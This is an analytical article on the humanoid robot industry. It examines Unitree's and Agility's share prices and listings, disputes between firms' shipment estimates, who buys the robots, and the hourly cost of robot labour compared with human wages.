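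On 19 August 2027, another 229 million shares, 7.6 times the present tradable supply, become free to trade. 王 considers the current price inflated and calls that date the real test. A lock-up expiry like this can also help show whether a high price reflects a shortage of shares or optimism about robots.

Pessimists have had little influence on Unitree's share price. China's securities regulator suspended a main source of shares for short sellers in July 2024, and few Unitree shareholders remain both pessimistic and able to sell for long. Investors who want to bet on humanoids also have few alternatives on the mainland exchanges, where Unitree was the first humanoid maker to list. They should have more as its competitors list. At least 46 robotics-related companies have applied to list in Hong Kong, more than a tenth of all applicants there.

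Unitree's first-day jump is less informative than it looks. New Chinese shares have risen 226% on average on their first day over the past three years, according to *China's robot champion rose 460%. Then it fell 45%* (Dina, 2026), which draws on Reuters reporting. Issue prices in China are evidently well below what investors will pay, whatever the company makes. An average jump would have taken Unitree to about 492 yuan. It closed 72% above that, and only this difference could reflect unusual enthusiasm for humanoids.

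Dong Baozhen, who runs a Beijing asset management firm, told Reuters that the gap between the issue price and the first-day price means "either one of them must be wrong". Dong thinks the first-day price was wrong. The issue price was probably wrong too, at least as a guide to what investors would pay, because the shares never fell below 400 yuan in the following months.

### Whether the fall was a return to normal

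Several Chinese commentators saw the August fall in Unitree's share price as healthy. Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the AI company SenseTime, called it "a return to rational pricing, not a signal of worsening fundamentals" in an interview for *Unitree's post-IPO stock pullback tests how investors value humanoid robot pioneer commercialization* (Zhang, 2026). On this view, the price fell because excitement had faded, as the business had changed little in a week. Tian also said Unitree would need years of high growth to sustain even the lower price.

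This reply is right that a falling share price does not mean the robots have failed. But accepting it means accepting that the opening price was too high, which is what people who call it a bubble were arguing. And if investors had returned to reason at 591 yuan, it is hard to explain the autumn's later fall to 404 and rise to more than 800, all within about eleven weeks.

Some of the autumn rise may have been a response to real news. In early November, an Apple research team published a control system it had tested on Unitree's G1 humanoid. In unfamiliar surroundings, the robot completed single tasks 91% of the time on average, although people still had to write prompts and design key movements for each new kind of task. The result was good publicity for the G1 as a research machine, but it did not show that factories were buying the robot.

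Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, had also become more optimistic. In August, he expected the breakthrough that would make robots broadly useful to take two to ten years. By late October, he expected it to take one to three. At a discount rate of 10%, profits three years away are worth almost twice as much today as the same profits ten years away. An investor who believed the new timetable therefore had some reason to accept the doubling of the share price. But Wang's company benefits from a high share price, and its accounts contained no matching improvement.

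### Agility's shareholders take the cash

Agility Robotics, the Oregon company that makes the Digit robot, went public in the United States through a SPAC, a listed shell company that raises cash and then merges with a private firm. Before the merger, the shell's shareholders can either keep their shares and own a stake in the new company or return them for a known sum, their part of the cash.

The merger valued Agility at $2.5 billion, more than a thousand times the 2025 sales of $1.8 million reported in Radar Digital's *Agility Robotics debuts on Nasdaq* (2026). Shareholders in the shell company, Churchill Capital Corp XI, took back $261.8 million, or 61% of its cash, at about $10.29 a share. That left $164.1 million for Agility, according to secwatch.observer's *Agility Robotics closes SPAC merger at $2.5B equity value* (2026). Investors led by the electronics manufacturer Foxconn put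 in another $201 million at $10 a share, and a funding round in July had brought in $100 million.

Rojas (2026), in *Agility Robotics becomes first public pure-play humanoid robot maker*, reported that more than 84% of the votes cast were in favour of the merger. The vote reveals little about demand for the shares, because a shareholder can approve a merger and still take the cash. The withdrawals are also ambiguous, because many funds buy SPAC shares mainly for the guaranteed cash and withdraw it whatever company the SPAC plans to buy. Still, most of the SPAC's money belonged to investors who chose $10.29 in cash over a share in a humanoid robot maker.

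Agility's shares opened at $11.26 on 5 November. By the afternoon of 18 November they had fallen to $6.94, according to FinancialContent's *Agility Robotics, Inc*. That was 38% below the opening price and about a third below what the departing shareholders had received. At that price, the company's 242 million shares were worth about $1.7 billion.

Agility also had few freely tradable shares. The shell's remaining shareholders held about 16 million, under 7% of the total, and the shares that went to Agility's previous owners are locked up for 180 days. The lock-up should end in early May 2027, or sooner if the shares trade above $12 for long enough. The small supply did not push up Agility's price as it did Unitree's in Shanghai, so a shortage of shares cannot fully explain Unitree's valuation. Demand matters too, and American buyers were evidently not eager to invest in a company with tiny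 sales and a large loss.

### Companies that have not listed

Boston Dynamics, the American robot maker that Hyundai controls, shelved its plan to list its shares. An owner might do that because it expects a poor price or because it doesn't need the money, so the decision is weak evidence of what investors think. Pan Helin, a member of an expert committee at China's industry ministry, told Zhang that Boston Dynamics had worked on humanoids for more than a decade without selling them at scale, and had changed owners several times.

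Chinese regulators have slowed stock-market listings by humanoid robot makers. On 28 August Li Chao, the planning agency's spokesperson, told companies not to rush into robotics, following a bubble warning the previous November. Slower listings may protect small investors from weak companies, but they also keep humanoid shares scarce, which helps support the prices of those already listed.

For most other humanoid makers, the only prices come from funding rounds. Figure, a Californian company, announced in September 2025 that investors had valued it at $39 billion, 15 times its valuation in February 2024. Apptronik, a Texan rival, reached a valuation of about $5 billion in February 2026. According to press reports in September 2025, 1X, which makes a humanoid for homes, was seeking money at a valuation of at least $10 billion. Skild AI's valuation passed $14 billion in January 2026.

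To return 10% a year to investors for ten years, Figure would have to be worth about $101 billion in 2035. At Shanghai's industry price-to-earnings ratio of 38.56, that value would require a yearly profit of $2.6 billion. With a profit margin of 10%, Figure would need yearly sales of $26 billion, well above what factories now spend on industrial robots a year.

A valuation from a funding round is weaker evidence than a share price. A few investors negotiate it, anyone who thinks it too high stays out, and it can be more than a year old. Outsiders usually cannot see the company's accounts. The investors can, and their willingness to commit money for years once they have seen the accounts gives the valuation some support.

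The way headline valuations are calculated also tends to overstate what a start-up is worth. If a fund pays $100 million for a tenth of a company, the headline valuation is $1 billion. That figure is correct only if all the shares are worth the same, but the fund's shares are usually worth more because they are safer. Venture funds usually have the right to get their money back before the founders and employees receive anything. If another company later buys the start-up for only $200 million, the fund gets $100 million, rather than the $20 million that a tenth of the price would come to.

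Agility's merger shows how much the price paid per share can differ between investors. Those who supplied the $100 million in July received about 12.96 million shares when the merger closed, so they paid about $7.72 per share. Foxconn's group paid $10. Two weeks after the listing, the market price was below both. Figure and Apptronik might do better or worse on the public market, but their shares have not yet traded there.

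### What the forecasts would justify

Market forecasts can make almost any of these prices look reasonable. The research firm International Data Corporation expects humanoid shipments to grow about 95% a year and exceed 510,000 in 2030. Xinhua, which reported that forecast, put Unitree's share of the 2025 market at 32.4%. If Unitree kept that share, it would ship about 165,000 humanoids in 2030.

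An investor who bought Unitree shares at the 1 December price would earn 10% a year to the end of 2030 if the company were then making a profit of about 11.5 billion yuan and its shares traded at the industry's price-to-earnings ratio. That profit would be about 69,000 yuan ($10,000) for each humanoid. In 2025 its profit from all products came to about 51,000 yuan per humanoid shipped. So Unitree would have to sell 30 times as many humanoids and earn more on each one, while its many Chinese competitors try to undercut it. Investors might accept less profit if they still expected rapid growth after 2030. But Unitree has already lost ground to its rival AgiBot, which shipped about 8,400 humanoids in the first half of 2026, against Unitree's 5,900.

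In 2024, Goldman Sachs raised its forecast for the humanoid robot market in 2035 from $6 billion to $38 billion, with about 1.4 million robots shipped that year. Morgan Stanley said in 2025 that the market, including supply chains, repairs and maintenance, could reach $5 trillion a year by 2050, with about a billion humanoids in use. It assumed that adoption would be slow until the mid-2030s and that the machines would become much cheaper.

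These figures are for sales, but shareholders receive only profits. If humanoid makers kept 10% of Goldman's $38 billion as profit in 2035 and investors paid 38.56 times that profit, the whole industry would be worth about $147 billion then, or $62 billion today at a 10% discount rate. Unitree, at about $44 billion, and Figure, at its 2025 valuation, already add up to more than $62 billion.

Morgan Stanley's forecast leads to the opposite conclusion. With the same margin and a lower ratio of 20, the industry would be worth $10 trillion in 2050 and about $1 trillion today. Present prices would look cheap if today's companies, rather than later entrants, earn most of the profit. Investors therefore cannot tell whether humanoid makers are overpriced as a group without knowing which bank's forecast is closer to the truth.

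Banks also have a financial interest in large forecasts, which encourage companies to list or issue shares and clients to trade, earning the banks fees and commissions. Their analysts aren't always optimistic, since Nomura's price target for Unitree and JPMorgan's first one were both far below the company's August share price. But a wrong forecast for 2050 does a bank little harm, because few clients will compare it with what happened.

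### Whether humanoid shares have had a run-up

The crash odds found by Greenwood and colleagues apply only to industries whose shares have beaten the market by 100 percentage points in two years. A fund that tracks the main American share index gained 9.6% in the year to 18 November 2026. If the market keeps rising at about that rate, a humanoid share index would have to gain about 120% in two years for those odds to apply.

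An index of humanoid makers alone can't yet be used to judge whether robot stocks are in a bubble. Unitree and Agility have traded for only a few months, and UBTech, which listed in Hong Kong in December 2023, is one of very few with a two-year record. Funds that track "humanoid" indices, such as KraneShares' KOID, which started only in June 2025, largely hold chipmakers, parts suppliers and carmakers. If such an index doubled, the rise might mostly reflect demand for AI chips.

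Unitree's return also depends on the starting price. By 1 December, its shares had risen 395% from the issue price but fallen 12% from their first closing price. Greenwood and colleagues used market prices, which exclude the issue price, so by their measure Unitree has had no run-up. The large gain went to the people who received shares before trading began.

The other warning signs are mixed. The queue of robotics companies waiting to list in Hong Kong suggests that heavy share issues are coming. Unitree's share price has been extremely volatile, but there is no calmer period to compare it with. Unusually large gains for the newest companies would be another bad sign, but Agility's shareholders have had losses. The test also requires two years of market prices, which Unitree will not have until August 2028.

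## Who buys the robots and what the makers earn

Unitree's shares have traded for only a short time, but the company has published three years of accounts. Sales are stronger evidence of demand than share prices, though only some sales suggest that robots make businesses more productive.

Shipment figures count all humanoid sales alike, but only some buyers find out whether the robots save money. A factory that buys ten, measures how much labour they save and then orders fifty more has done so, and has chosen them over human workers and ordinary machines. Other customers may also buy ten, but for different reasons. A university laboratory wants to study them. A rental firm hires them out to dance at shop openings, which works as long as the public finds them novel. A state-funded training centre has workers steer its robots through everyday tasks that the robots can't yet do, and records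 the movements as data for AI models. A company that owns part of the robot maker may buy partly to support its investment.

### Four counts of the same half-year

Analysts agree that shipments of humanoid robots are growing fast, but their totals differ. The research firm Omdia counted just over 13,000 in 2025, according to Fortune (2026), while the International Data Corporation, or IDC (2026), counted more than 18,000.

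Shipment estimates for the first half of 2026 vary more widely. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) compares figures from two research firms, Smart Analytics Global and Counterpoint, and a Chinese industry alliance. The alliance's figure for shipments by Chinese makers alone exceeds either firm's world total. TechNode (2026), which matches the Smart Analytics Global count, and Counterpoint Research (2026) give more detail, as does Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026), which reports IDC's figures.

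| Count, January–June 2026 | All humanoids | AgiBot | Unitree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | 8,400 | 5,900 |
| Counterpoint | over 22,000 | 9,700 | over 7,000 |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 | over 8,600 | about 5,000 |
| Chinese industry alliance | over 30,000 (Chinese makers only) | – | – |

The figures differ partly because they use different definitions. Unitree's own figure for 2025, over 5,500, leaves out robots with two arms on a wheeled base, while Counterpoint's total includes Galbot, which makes some robots of that kind. Definitions probably don't explain the whole difference, because IDC's total is higher than Counterpoint's, yet IDC credits Unitree with about 2,000 fewer robots.

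Shipment counts may also include robots that have not been sold, such as prototypes, robots on trial before an order and robots that makers keep for their own use. Morgan Stanley's forecast for China leaves out all three and counts only sales to outside customers, according to a report carried by the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026).

In the third quarter of 2026, makers shipped more than 16,000 humanoids by Counterpoint's count, about 45% above the average quarter in the first half. Robots that serve consumers in parks, shops and other public places accounted for most of the growth, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). In August, Counterpoint expected pilots in both services and industry to turn into large deployments in the second half of the year, and so far that prediction has been more accurate for services.

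### What the robots do after delivery

Counterpoint estimates that over 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went into entertainment, research or producing training data. Another 19% greeted, guided or served people. Manufacturing took 13% and warehousing 5%, together about 4,000 robots. At the 2025 rate, factories install around 300,000 industrial robots in six months, or about 75 for each humanoid that went to a factory or warehouse.

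IDC reports a similar split, with laboratories, classrooms, exhibition stages and government data centres taking 69% of shipments, down from 83.8% a year earlier. Smart Analytics Global, by contrast, classed more than 70% of shipments as industrial and commercial, up from about 50%.

Smart Analytics Global's findings appear to contradict the Counterpoint and IDC figures. Different categories could explain the gap if Smart Analytics Global sorted robots by owner and the others sorted them by job, since a dancing robot that belongs to a rental firm has a commercial owner and an entertainment use. But TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* groups performances with research and education when it describes Smart Analytics Global's findings, and names manufacturing and warehousing among the main routes to commercial scale. Unitree's disclosures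 about its own customers fit the Counterpoint and IDC figures much better, although Unitree sells more to researchers than some of its rivals do.

Counting robots understates factories' share of spending on humanoids, because factory models cost more. UBTech's Walker S2 sells for over $240,000, nearly 18 times the price of Unitree's small G1, according to Tech Buzz China's *Unitree Can Build the Body, Can It Build the Mind?*. In 2025, manufacturing brought in 17% of humanoid revenue and warehousing 6%, compared with 26% for entertainment and 22% for data production, according to Counterpoint Research's *Chinese Enterprises Leading Global Commercialization Wave of Humanoid Robots*.

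Some customers buy robots to record data that may help robots do useful work later. Until then, they can keep buying only while governments and investors are willing to fund them. If that funding stopped, the makers would lose these sales just as they found it harder to raise money themselves.

IDC estimates that the industry took in just over $740 million from humanoids in the first half of 2026. That revenue works out to just under $30,000 a robot, down from about $37,000 a year earlier, and equals about 2% of the $33.4 billion that venture funds invested in robotics of all kinds in the same six months.

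### Unitree earns a real profit, mostly from researchers

Unitree's accounts are the best available, because it had to publish them in order to list. These figures, in millions of yuan, come from Unitree's prospectus of May 2026:

| Year | Revenue | Revenue from humanoids | Profit excluding one-off items | Reported profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 159 | 3 | −18 | −11 |
| 2024 | 393 | 107 | 78 | 95 |
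| 2025 | 1,699 | 868 | 591 | 278 |

Nothing in these accounts suggests that the sales were artificial. A company propping up its sales would probably have thin margins from discounting or large unpaid bills from lending to its customers. After production costs, Unitree kept about 60 yuan of every 100 it took in during 2025, and at the end of the year customers owed it only 62 million yuan, less than 4% of annual revenue. Robot dogs, which already inspect power lines and tunnels, brought in another 698 million yuan.

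Research and education supplied 73.6% of Unitree's humanoid revenue in the first nine months of 2025, commercial uses such as demonstrations 17.4%, and industry 9.01%. These figures come from Unitree's replies to the stock exchange, cited in *Unitree IPO shows a real hardware business* (Hernández Dalas, 2026). *Unitree Goes Public* (ChinaTalk, 2026) reports that, according to Unitree, buyers outside universities mostly want the robots "for show", to attract people to shops, tourist sites and exhibitions.

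Live in the Future quotes Unitree's disclosure that 50–70% of its industrial humanoid revenue, which was 9.01% of all humanoid revenue, came from robots that receive visitors and guide them around company premises. That leaves roughly 3% to 4.5% of humanoid revenue for manufacturing and inspection. If the same split held for all of 2025, those two uses brought in between 23 and 39 million yuan, or about $3 million to $5.5 million.

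Some of the final users are also hard to identify, because Unitree sells partly through dealers and online shops. ChinaTalk names the online retailer JD.com as Unitree's biggest corporate customer. According to the prospectus, JD.com buys robots from Unitree and resells them, so at least some of those sales don't show who ended up with the robot.

Unitree concedes in its prospectus that factories hold back because, in many industrial settings, human workers, industrial robots and other automated equipment offer better value than robots like its own. After the listing, Pan Helin, the industry ministry adviser, argued similarly in Global Times' *Unitree Robotics shares plunge 18% on 2nd trading day* (2026) that humanoids struggle to outperform industrial robots in factories and robot vacuums in homes. Unitree expects research, education, shows and services to remain the main uses in the short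 and medium term, with factories and households following later.

### Sales are rising faster than profit

Unitree's revenue more than quadrupled in 2025. Growth slowed to 68% in the first quarter of 2026, when revenue was 423 million yuan. The company blamed the slowdown on a larger starting base, cooling excitement about the industry and stronger competition.

Growth has fluctuated since then. Revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was 1,817 million yuan, up 56% from a year earlier, and third-quarter revenue rose 70% to 665 million, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Subtracting the first and third quarters leaves about 729 million yuan for the second, up 39% from a year earlier. Because growth varies this much between quarters, one strong or weak quarter is poor evidence of a trend.

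Global Times reports that Unitree's net profit rose 270.54% to 387 million yuan in the first nine months of 2026. The comparison is misleading because a large non-cash charge for share grants reduced the 2025 profit. Excluding one-off items, Unitree earned 430.6 million yuan in the first nine months of 2025, according to an English translation of its March filing by saranormous (2026). The 2026 profit is about 10% below that figure, and the fall is larger if it includes one-off gains.

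Much of the decline resulted from Unitree's own spending decisions. In the first quarter it spent an extra 38 million yuan on research and paid heavily for publicity around China's New Year television gala, and its profit excluding one-off items halved to 40 million yuan. The research may pay off. But if Unitree has to advertise on national television to keep up public interest, its robots are closer to a consumer novelty than a machine tool.

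The prospectus also warns that demand from rental firms may be short-lived, and that a decline could spread to the manufacturers and start a price war. *Humanoid Robots Go Public*, published by eWeek, reports that the average price of a humanoid has already fallen from 593,400 yuan in 2023 to 167,600 in 2025. Unitree's margins rose over the same period because it makes most of its own parts and shifted to smaller models, but a price war would be harder to absorb.

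### AgiBot and UBTech set higher targets

AgiBot, based in Shanghai, took in nearly 2 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, compared with 1.05 billion in all of 2025, its co-founder Peng Zhihui told reporters. It aims for more than 10 billion yuan in 2027. If the second half of 2026 matches the first, revenue in 2027 would have to be at least two and a half times that of 2026 to meet the target. Peng gave no profit figure in the Global Times report, so outsiders can't tell whether AgiBot makes money on these sales.

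AgiBot told Global Times that its shipments prove it can manufacture robots steadily and at scale, and deploy them effectively. The manufacturing claim is fair, since building 20,000 humanoids by September is much harder than building a prototype. How effectively customers use them is less clear. Counterpoint reports that China's entertainment rental firms widely use AgiBot's X2, and that groups of its G2 robots are on production lines at Longcheer, an electronics manufacturer, and Joyson, which makes car parts. If those two manufacturers bought more robots after a year of use, that could be strong evidence of productivity.

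UBTech's customers are more relevant here. They are concentrated in car and electronics manufacturing, according to Counterpoint. The company has raised its 2026 target for the Walker S series from 2,000–3,000 robots to 5,000. It delivered about 1,000 humanoids of all kinds in the first half, roughly as many as BTW Media reports for all of 2025, so it would need to deliver at least 4,000 Walker S robots in the second half to reach its target. A company normally raises a target because it has orders, but a carmaker's order may be for a trial, and some factories could be buying robots to collect data in a realistic setting.

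### Tesla's Optimus has no outside customers

Tesla has made the largest promises. In July 2024 its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that Tesla would make useful humanoid robots in low volume for its own use in 2025 and, he hoped, in high volume for other companies in 2026. In March 2025 he told staff that Tesla hoped to build about 5,000 Optimus robots that year.

Tesla aims to make a million humanoids a year. By Omdia's count, it shipped a few hundred or fewer in 2025, so it missed its first production target by a factor of ten or more. By May 2026 Tesla had announced small-scale trial production of the third version of Optimus. It still did not sell the robot to the public and used it mainly for internal development and testing, according to Unitree's prospectus. Unitree is a competitor, but it had little reason to play down Tesla in a document where it names Tesla as a threat.

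Optimus is late but could still succeed, as Tesla's late cars did. Tesla makes the robot, funds it and is its only customer, so deliveries to its own factories would not show that anyone else wants it. Internal use would be more convincing if Tesla published how many hours of labour the robots save and what they cost to run.

### Agility's $300 million of orders

Agility Robotics had net sales of $1.8 million in 2025 and an operating loss of $140 million, or about $78 for every dollar of sales. Crowe (2026), in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*, takes the sales and loss figures from the company's S-4, the form American companies file before merging with a SPAC (a listed shell company). Agility also used about $100 million in cash.

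Unitree's prospectus includes an estimate that Agility, an American company, shipped about 150 humanoids in 2025. Agility has not confirmed this. If the estimate is right, Agility's sales came to only $12,000 a robot, whereas it plans to rent out its next model for about $102,000 a year. Either the estimate is too high, or customers paid little or nothing for many of the robots, or many arrived late in the year.

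Despite those small sales, Agility reports orders worth more than $300 million. Crowe describes them as "multi-year Digit v5 orders from one customer" that Agility expects to fulfil over the coming years. secwatch.observer's *Agility Robotics-Churchill XI SPAC set to close Nov 4* (2026), an automatically generated summary of a filing from October, calls them "committed". How firm that commitment is depends on whether the customer can cancel or shrink the order if the robots are late, slow or unreliable, and neither account gives those terms.

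The customer cannot have tested the finished product at scale, because Agility reported the orders before it unveiled Digit 5 on 15 September 2026. It plans to ship the first robots to selected customers in the first half of 2027 and to sell them generally by the end of that year. However Agility describes the purchase, a careful buyer would make spending $300 million on an unreleased machine depend on its performance.

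Agility expects to earn $535,000 from renting out one robot for five years, so the $300 million order would cover about 560 robots. If the customer takes them all, Agility would earn $60 million a year, which is 33 times its 2025 sales but less than half its 2025 operating loss. Agility plans for about 800 Digit 5 robots in 2027 and 7,000 by 2030, so it needs many more customers, and losing this one would be a severe setback.

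### Which orders are worth most as evidence

An order reveals more when the customer has money at risk and knows how well the robot works. From weakest to strongest:

| Kind of order | What the customer risks | What the customer knows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Letter of intent | Almost nothing | The maker's claims |
| Order it can cancel | Perhaps a deposit | The maker's claims and demonstrations |
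| Free or subsidised pilot | Staff time | How the robot does under supervision |
| Paid pilot | A fee and staff time | The same, with more reason to judge it strictly |
| First purchase at full price | The robots and their integration cost | The pilot's results |
| Repeat purchase at full price | A larger sum | Its own records of cost and output |

A customer that receives a subsidy, or owns part of the maker, risks less money than the price suggests, so its purchase deserves less weight as evidence. A repeat order from a laboratory adds to the maker's sales, but it usually means that the laboratory has another project, not that the first robots saved labour.

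In its October filing, Agility reports more than 30 prospective customers, a pilot expected in 2027 at the farm-machinery maker AGCO, and three other manufacturers in paid programmes. It also says the logistics company GXO is extending its use of Digit to two more sites. The GXO expansion probably involves far less money than the $300 million order, but it is better evidence because GXO has already worked with the robots. The evidence would be stronger if the companies disclosed the price and the number of robots.

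### The makers' case for selling to researchers first

Supporters of humanoids are not worried that many of the customers are universities. Hernández Dalas argues that research and education are real markets and can be useful early markets for a new kind of robot. Researchers tolerate faults, write their own software and publish what they learn, which makes the robot more useful to the next customer. Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences told Global Times that the industry has moved beyond its early reliance on demonstration orders and government-backed pilots. The falling share of laboratories and stages in IDC's count gives that view some support.

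Unitree's robot dogs began as a research product and have since found practical work. Unitree launched its first one in 2017, and university laboratories were among the earliest buyers. Commercial and industrial revenue from the dogs more than doubled in 2024, according to ChinaTalk, and power companies and fire services now use them for inspections and emergencies. But research and education remained the most reliable source of revenue. IDC estimated in Unitree's prospectus that the world market for four-legged robots was about 20,000 machines and $180 million in 2024, seven years after Unitree's first launch. Consumer models, mostly for teaching and entertainment, made up 72% of the machines.

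Humanoids might spread faster, since their software is improving quickly and hands let them do more jobs than a robot dog can. They will have to spread faster to meet the forecasts behind today's share prices. IDC now expects more than 750,000 to ship in 2030, up from the 510,000 it forecast in April. Universities will probably buy only a small share of those, so most of Unitree's new customers would have to come from markets that supplied only about a quarter of its humanoid revenue in 2025.

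## What an hour of robot work costs

Before placing a large order for humanoid robots, a factory needs to know what an hour of a robot's work costs so that it can compare that with a worker's wage. Published estimates range from $2 to more than $50. They include different costs and are based on different expected working hours, and some are for robots that don't exist yet.

### The formula

A robot's yearly cost, C, is

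C = (purchase price + integration cost) ÷ years of life + maintenance + software + energy + supervision

Integration cost is the cost of fitting the robot to a particular job. Supervision cost is the pay of the people who watch the robot and help it when it gets stuck.

The useful result is the cost of a human-equivalent hour, the amount of robot work that matches one hour of a person's output. If the robot does productive work for h hours a year at a speed s, where 1 means as fast as a person, then

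cost of a human-equivalent hour = C ÷ (h × s)

A robot that costs $50,000 a year and works 2,500 hours at 80% of a person's speed costs $25 per human-equivalent hour. If a robot costs C a year and works at a fraction s of a person's speed, and a worker costs w an hour, including taxes and benefits, the robot breaks even when it works C ÷ (w × s) hours a year.

Hours that the robot spends charging, waiting for parts or broken down don't count towards h, though most of its costs continue whether it works or not. A worker has idle time too, but an employer can often cut a worker's hours or find them another task when business is slow.

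### Where the $2, $12 and $35 come from

Navin Chaddha, a venture capitalist, and Mark Minevich (2026) compare three figures for the hourly cost of a robot in *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?* The figure is $2 from the consultancy Roland Berger, $10 to $12 from the bank JPMorgan, and more than $35 in reports on early industrial deployments.

Chaddha and Minevich write that the $2 covers energy, software, a network connection and scheduled maintenance, but not the machine. Rojas (2026), in *A warehouse robot's sticker price promises $2 an hour of labor*, gives the same list but adds depreciation, which is the purchase price spread over the robot's life, so that version counts the machine's price while also saying it is excluded. The original source, Roland Berger's *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026), gives no breakdown, only an "hourly operating rate of approximately USD 2". Roland Berger's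 press release *Labor for 2 dollars per hour* (2026) calls it a running cost that humanoids could reach in the future, which suggests that the machine is extra.

The $2 an hour leaves out the robot's purchase price, but it is low mainly because it assumes a much cheaper robot than anyone can buy today. Roland Berger expects an advanced humanoid to cost $20,000 to $30,000 in 2035. Over five years of two-shift work, or 20,000 hours, a $25,000 robot would add only $1.25 an hour. A $200,000 robot, about what Agility Robotics plans to charge for its next Digit, would add $10 an hour.

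Chaddha and Minevich don't list which costs JPMorgan counted, but their example shows that a figure of that size can include the robot's purchase price. A $90,000 robot that works 2,000 hours a year for five years costs $9 an hour, and maintenance and other expenses might bring that to $12.

Agility has given the same range as JPMorgan for running Digit, so the two figures may not be independent. The range roughly fits Agility's own costs. *Agility Robotics* (Sankar, 2026), an analysis for the venture firm Dynamo, takes these costs from the company's stock-market filing: about $150,000 for parts, $15,000 for delivery and installation, and $15,000 a year for servicing. The total over five years is $240,000, or $12 an hour at 4,000 hours a year and $10 at 4,800. But these are the maker's costs, and customers will pay a good deal more.

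According to Chaddha and Minevich, the figures above $35 come from robots that worked few hours and needed a lot of human supervision. They describe trials fairly well but may overstate what the same robots would cost in steady use.

None of these hourly figures accounts for speed. JPMorgan estimates that it currently takes about two humanoids to match one worker, which raises its $10 to $12 hourly cost to $20 to $24 per human-equivalent hour. According to OODA Loop's *1 humanoid robot at $5/hour can do the work of 2 humans*, Morgan Stanley assumed that one robot costing $5 an hour could do the work of two people, which comes to $2.50 per human-equivalent hour. Including speed widens the gap between the banks' estimates from a little over twofold to at least eightfold.

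### Agility's own example

Agility's filing contains the most detailed public prices for a factory humanoid. A buyer would pay about $200,000 for a Digit 5, $20,000 for deployment and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance, as Crowe reported. That adds up to $400,000 over an assumed life of five years, or $80,000 a year. If Digit works as fast as a person:

- One shift: $80,000 ÷ 2,000 hours = $40 an hour
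- Two shifts: $80,000 ÷ 4,000 hours = $20 an hour
- Break-even against a $30 worker: $80,000 ÷ $30 ≈ 2,700 hours a year

The calculation leaves out interest. If the buyer could earn 10% a year elsewhere, tying up $220,000 in a robot costs about $14,000 more a year and raises the break-even to about 3,100 hours.

The comparison also depends on what a worker costs. Agility uses about $30 an hour. Sankar takes the median American wage for people who move goods by hand, $18.38, adds taxes and benefits or an agency's fee, and gets $24 to $28. To match a worker who costs $26 an hour, Digit has to work almost 3,100 hours a year, even without interest. Agility's higher figure makes Digit look like better value, though many factories do pay more than the median.

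Agility's chief executive, Peggy Johnson, once said the company was aiming for a payback period of under two years against a $30-an-hour worker, according to The Robot Report. At the Digit 5's planned prices, a buyer that runs two shifts would recover its money in about 2.6 years. To bring that below two years, the robot would have to work about 4,900 hours a year. On one shift, the robot would wear out before the nine-year payback period ended.

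Customers can also rent Digit under a robots-as-a-service contract, for $8,500 a month plus a $25,000 deployment fee. Rojas calculates that this comes to $51 an hour if the robot works a single shift, 40 hours a week, and $17 an hour if it works two ten-hour shifts a day, six days a week. A rented Digit has to work about 68 hours a week to cost less per hour than a worker who costs $30.50 an hour.

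Renting protects the customer if the robot doesn't last. Over three years, buying costs $328,000 and renting $331,000, so a customer that doubts Digit will stay useful for longer than that pays only $3,000 more to rent. That doubt is reasonable, since Agility cut the recorded value of its equipment, mostly robots at customers' sites, by $2.8 million in 2025. Sankar suspects that earlier Digits were going out of use before their five years were up.

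Agility's largest customer has better terms. Its $300 million order is for 1,000 robots on three-year rentals and depends on Agility meeting agreed milestones. Sankar notes that the customer will also receive warrants, which are rights to buy Agility shares at a set price, as the robots are deployed. The value of these warrants brings the customer's true cost per hour below the list price.

### Speed and hours matter more than price

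If Digit works at half a person's speed, as JPMorgan's ratio implies, a buyer has to run it for about 5,300 hours a year, or more than 14 hours every day, to break even against a worker who costs $30 an hour.

Supervision adds another $3 to each robot-hour if someone who costs $30 an hour looks after ten robots. The table starts from Agility's purchase prices and changes one or two assumptions at a time.

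| Assumption | Cost on one shift | Cost on two shifts | Hours a year to beat a $30 worker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agility's figures, as fast as a person | $40 | $20 | 2,700 |
| Robot costs half as much to buy | $30 | $15 | 2,000 |
| One supervisor for ten robots | $43 | $23 | 3,000 |
| Robot lasts three years | $55 | $27 | 3,600 |
| Half a person's speed | $80 | $40 | 5,300 |
| Half speed, one supervisor for ten robots | $86 | $46 | 6,700 |
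| Half speed, one supervisor for five robots | $92 | $52 | 8,900 |

(Costs are per human-equivalent hour.)

Halving the robot's speed or its working hours doubles the cost. Halving the purchase price cuts the cost by only a quarter, because the purchase price makes up half of what the customer pays over five years. The last row is impossible because it requires more than the 8,760 hours in a year.

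Supervision is cheap if robots rarely need help. Shaun Edwards (2026), in *Humanoids won't scale on factory floors until costs drop*, thinks one person can supervise 50 or more robots, which would add 60 cents to each robot-hour. If each robot has its own operator steering it remotely, the factory saves no labour.

Owners can't always choose how many hours a robot works. Most humanoids run for only two to four hours on a charge, according to the consultancy McKinsey. Its paper *Humanoid robots* lists longer running time ahead of lower prices among the problems to solve. Agility says its new model can work 20 hours a day. But Sankar points out that a warehouse running one shift in February has no work for it at night. A better battery won't change that. The research firm IDTechEx therefore models high, medium and low utilisation instead of publishing one figure for every site, ITWeb reports.

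### What cheaper hardware can and cannot do

Goldman Sachs estimated that the parts for an advanced humanoid fell from about $250,000 to $150,000 in the year to 2023. Agility still expects to spend about $150,000 on parts for each Digit 5 at launch. This is a reason not to assume that costs will keep falling at the earlier rate, although the robots differ, so it doesn't prove that progress has stopped. McKinsey puts the cost of most prototypes at $150,000 to $500,000 and says it has to drop to between $20,000 and $50,000 for humanoids to compete with human labour in most industries.

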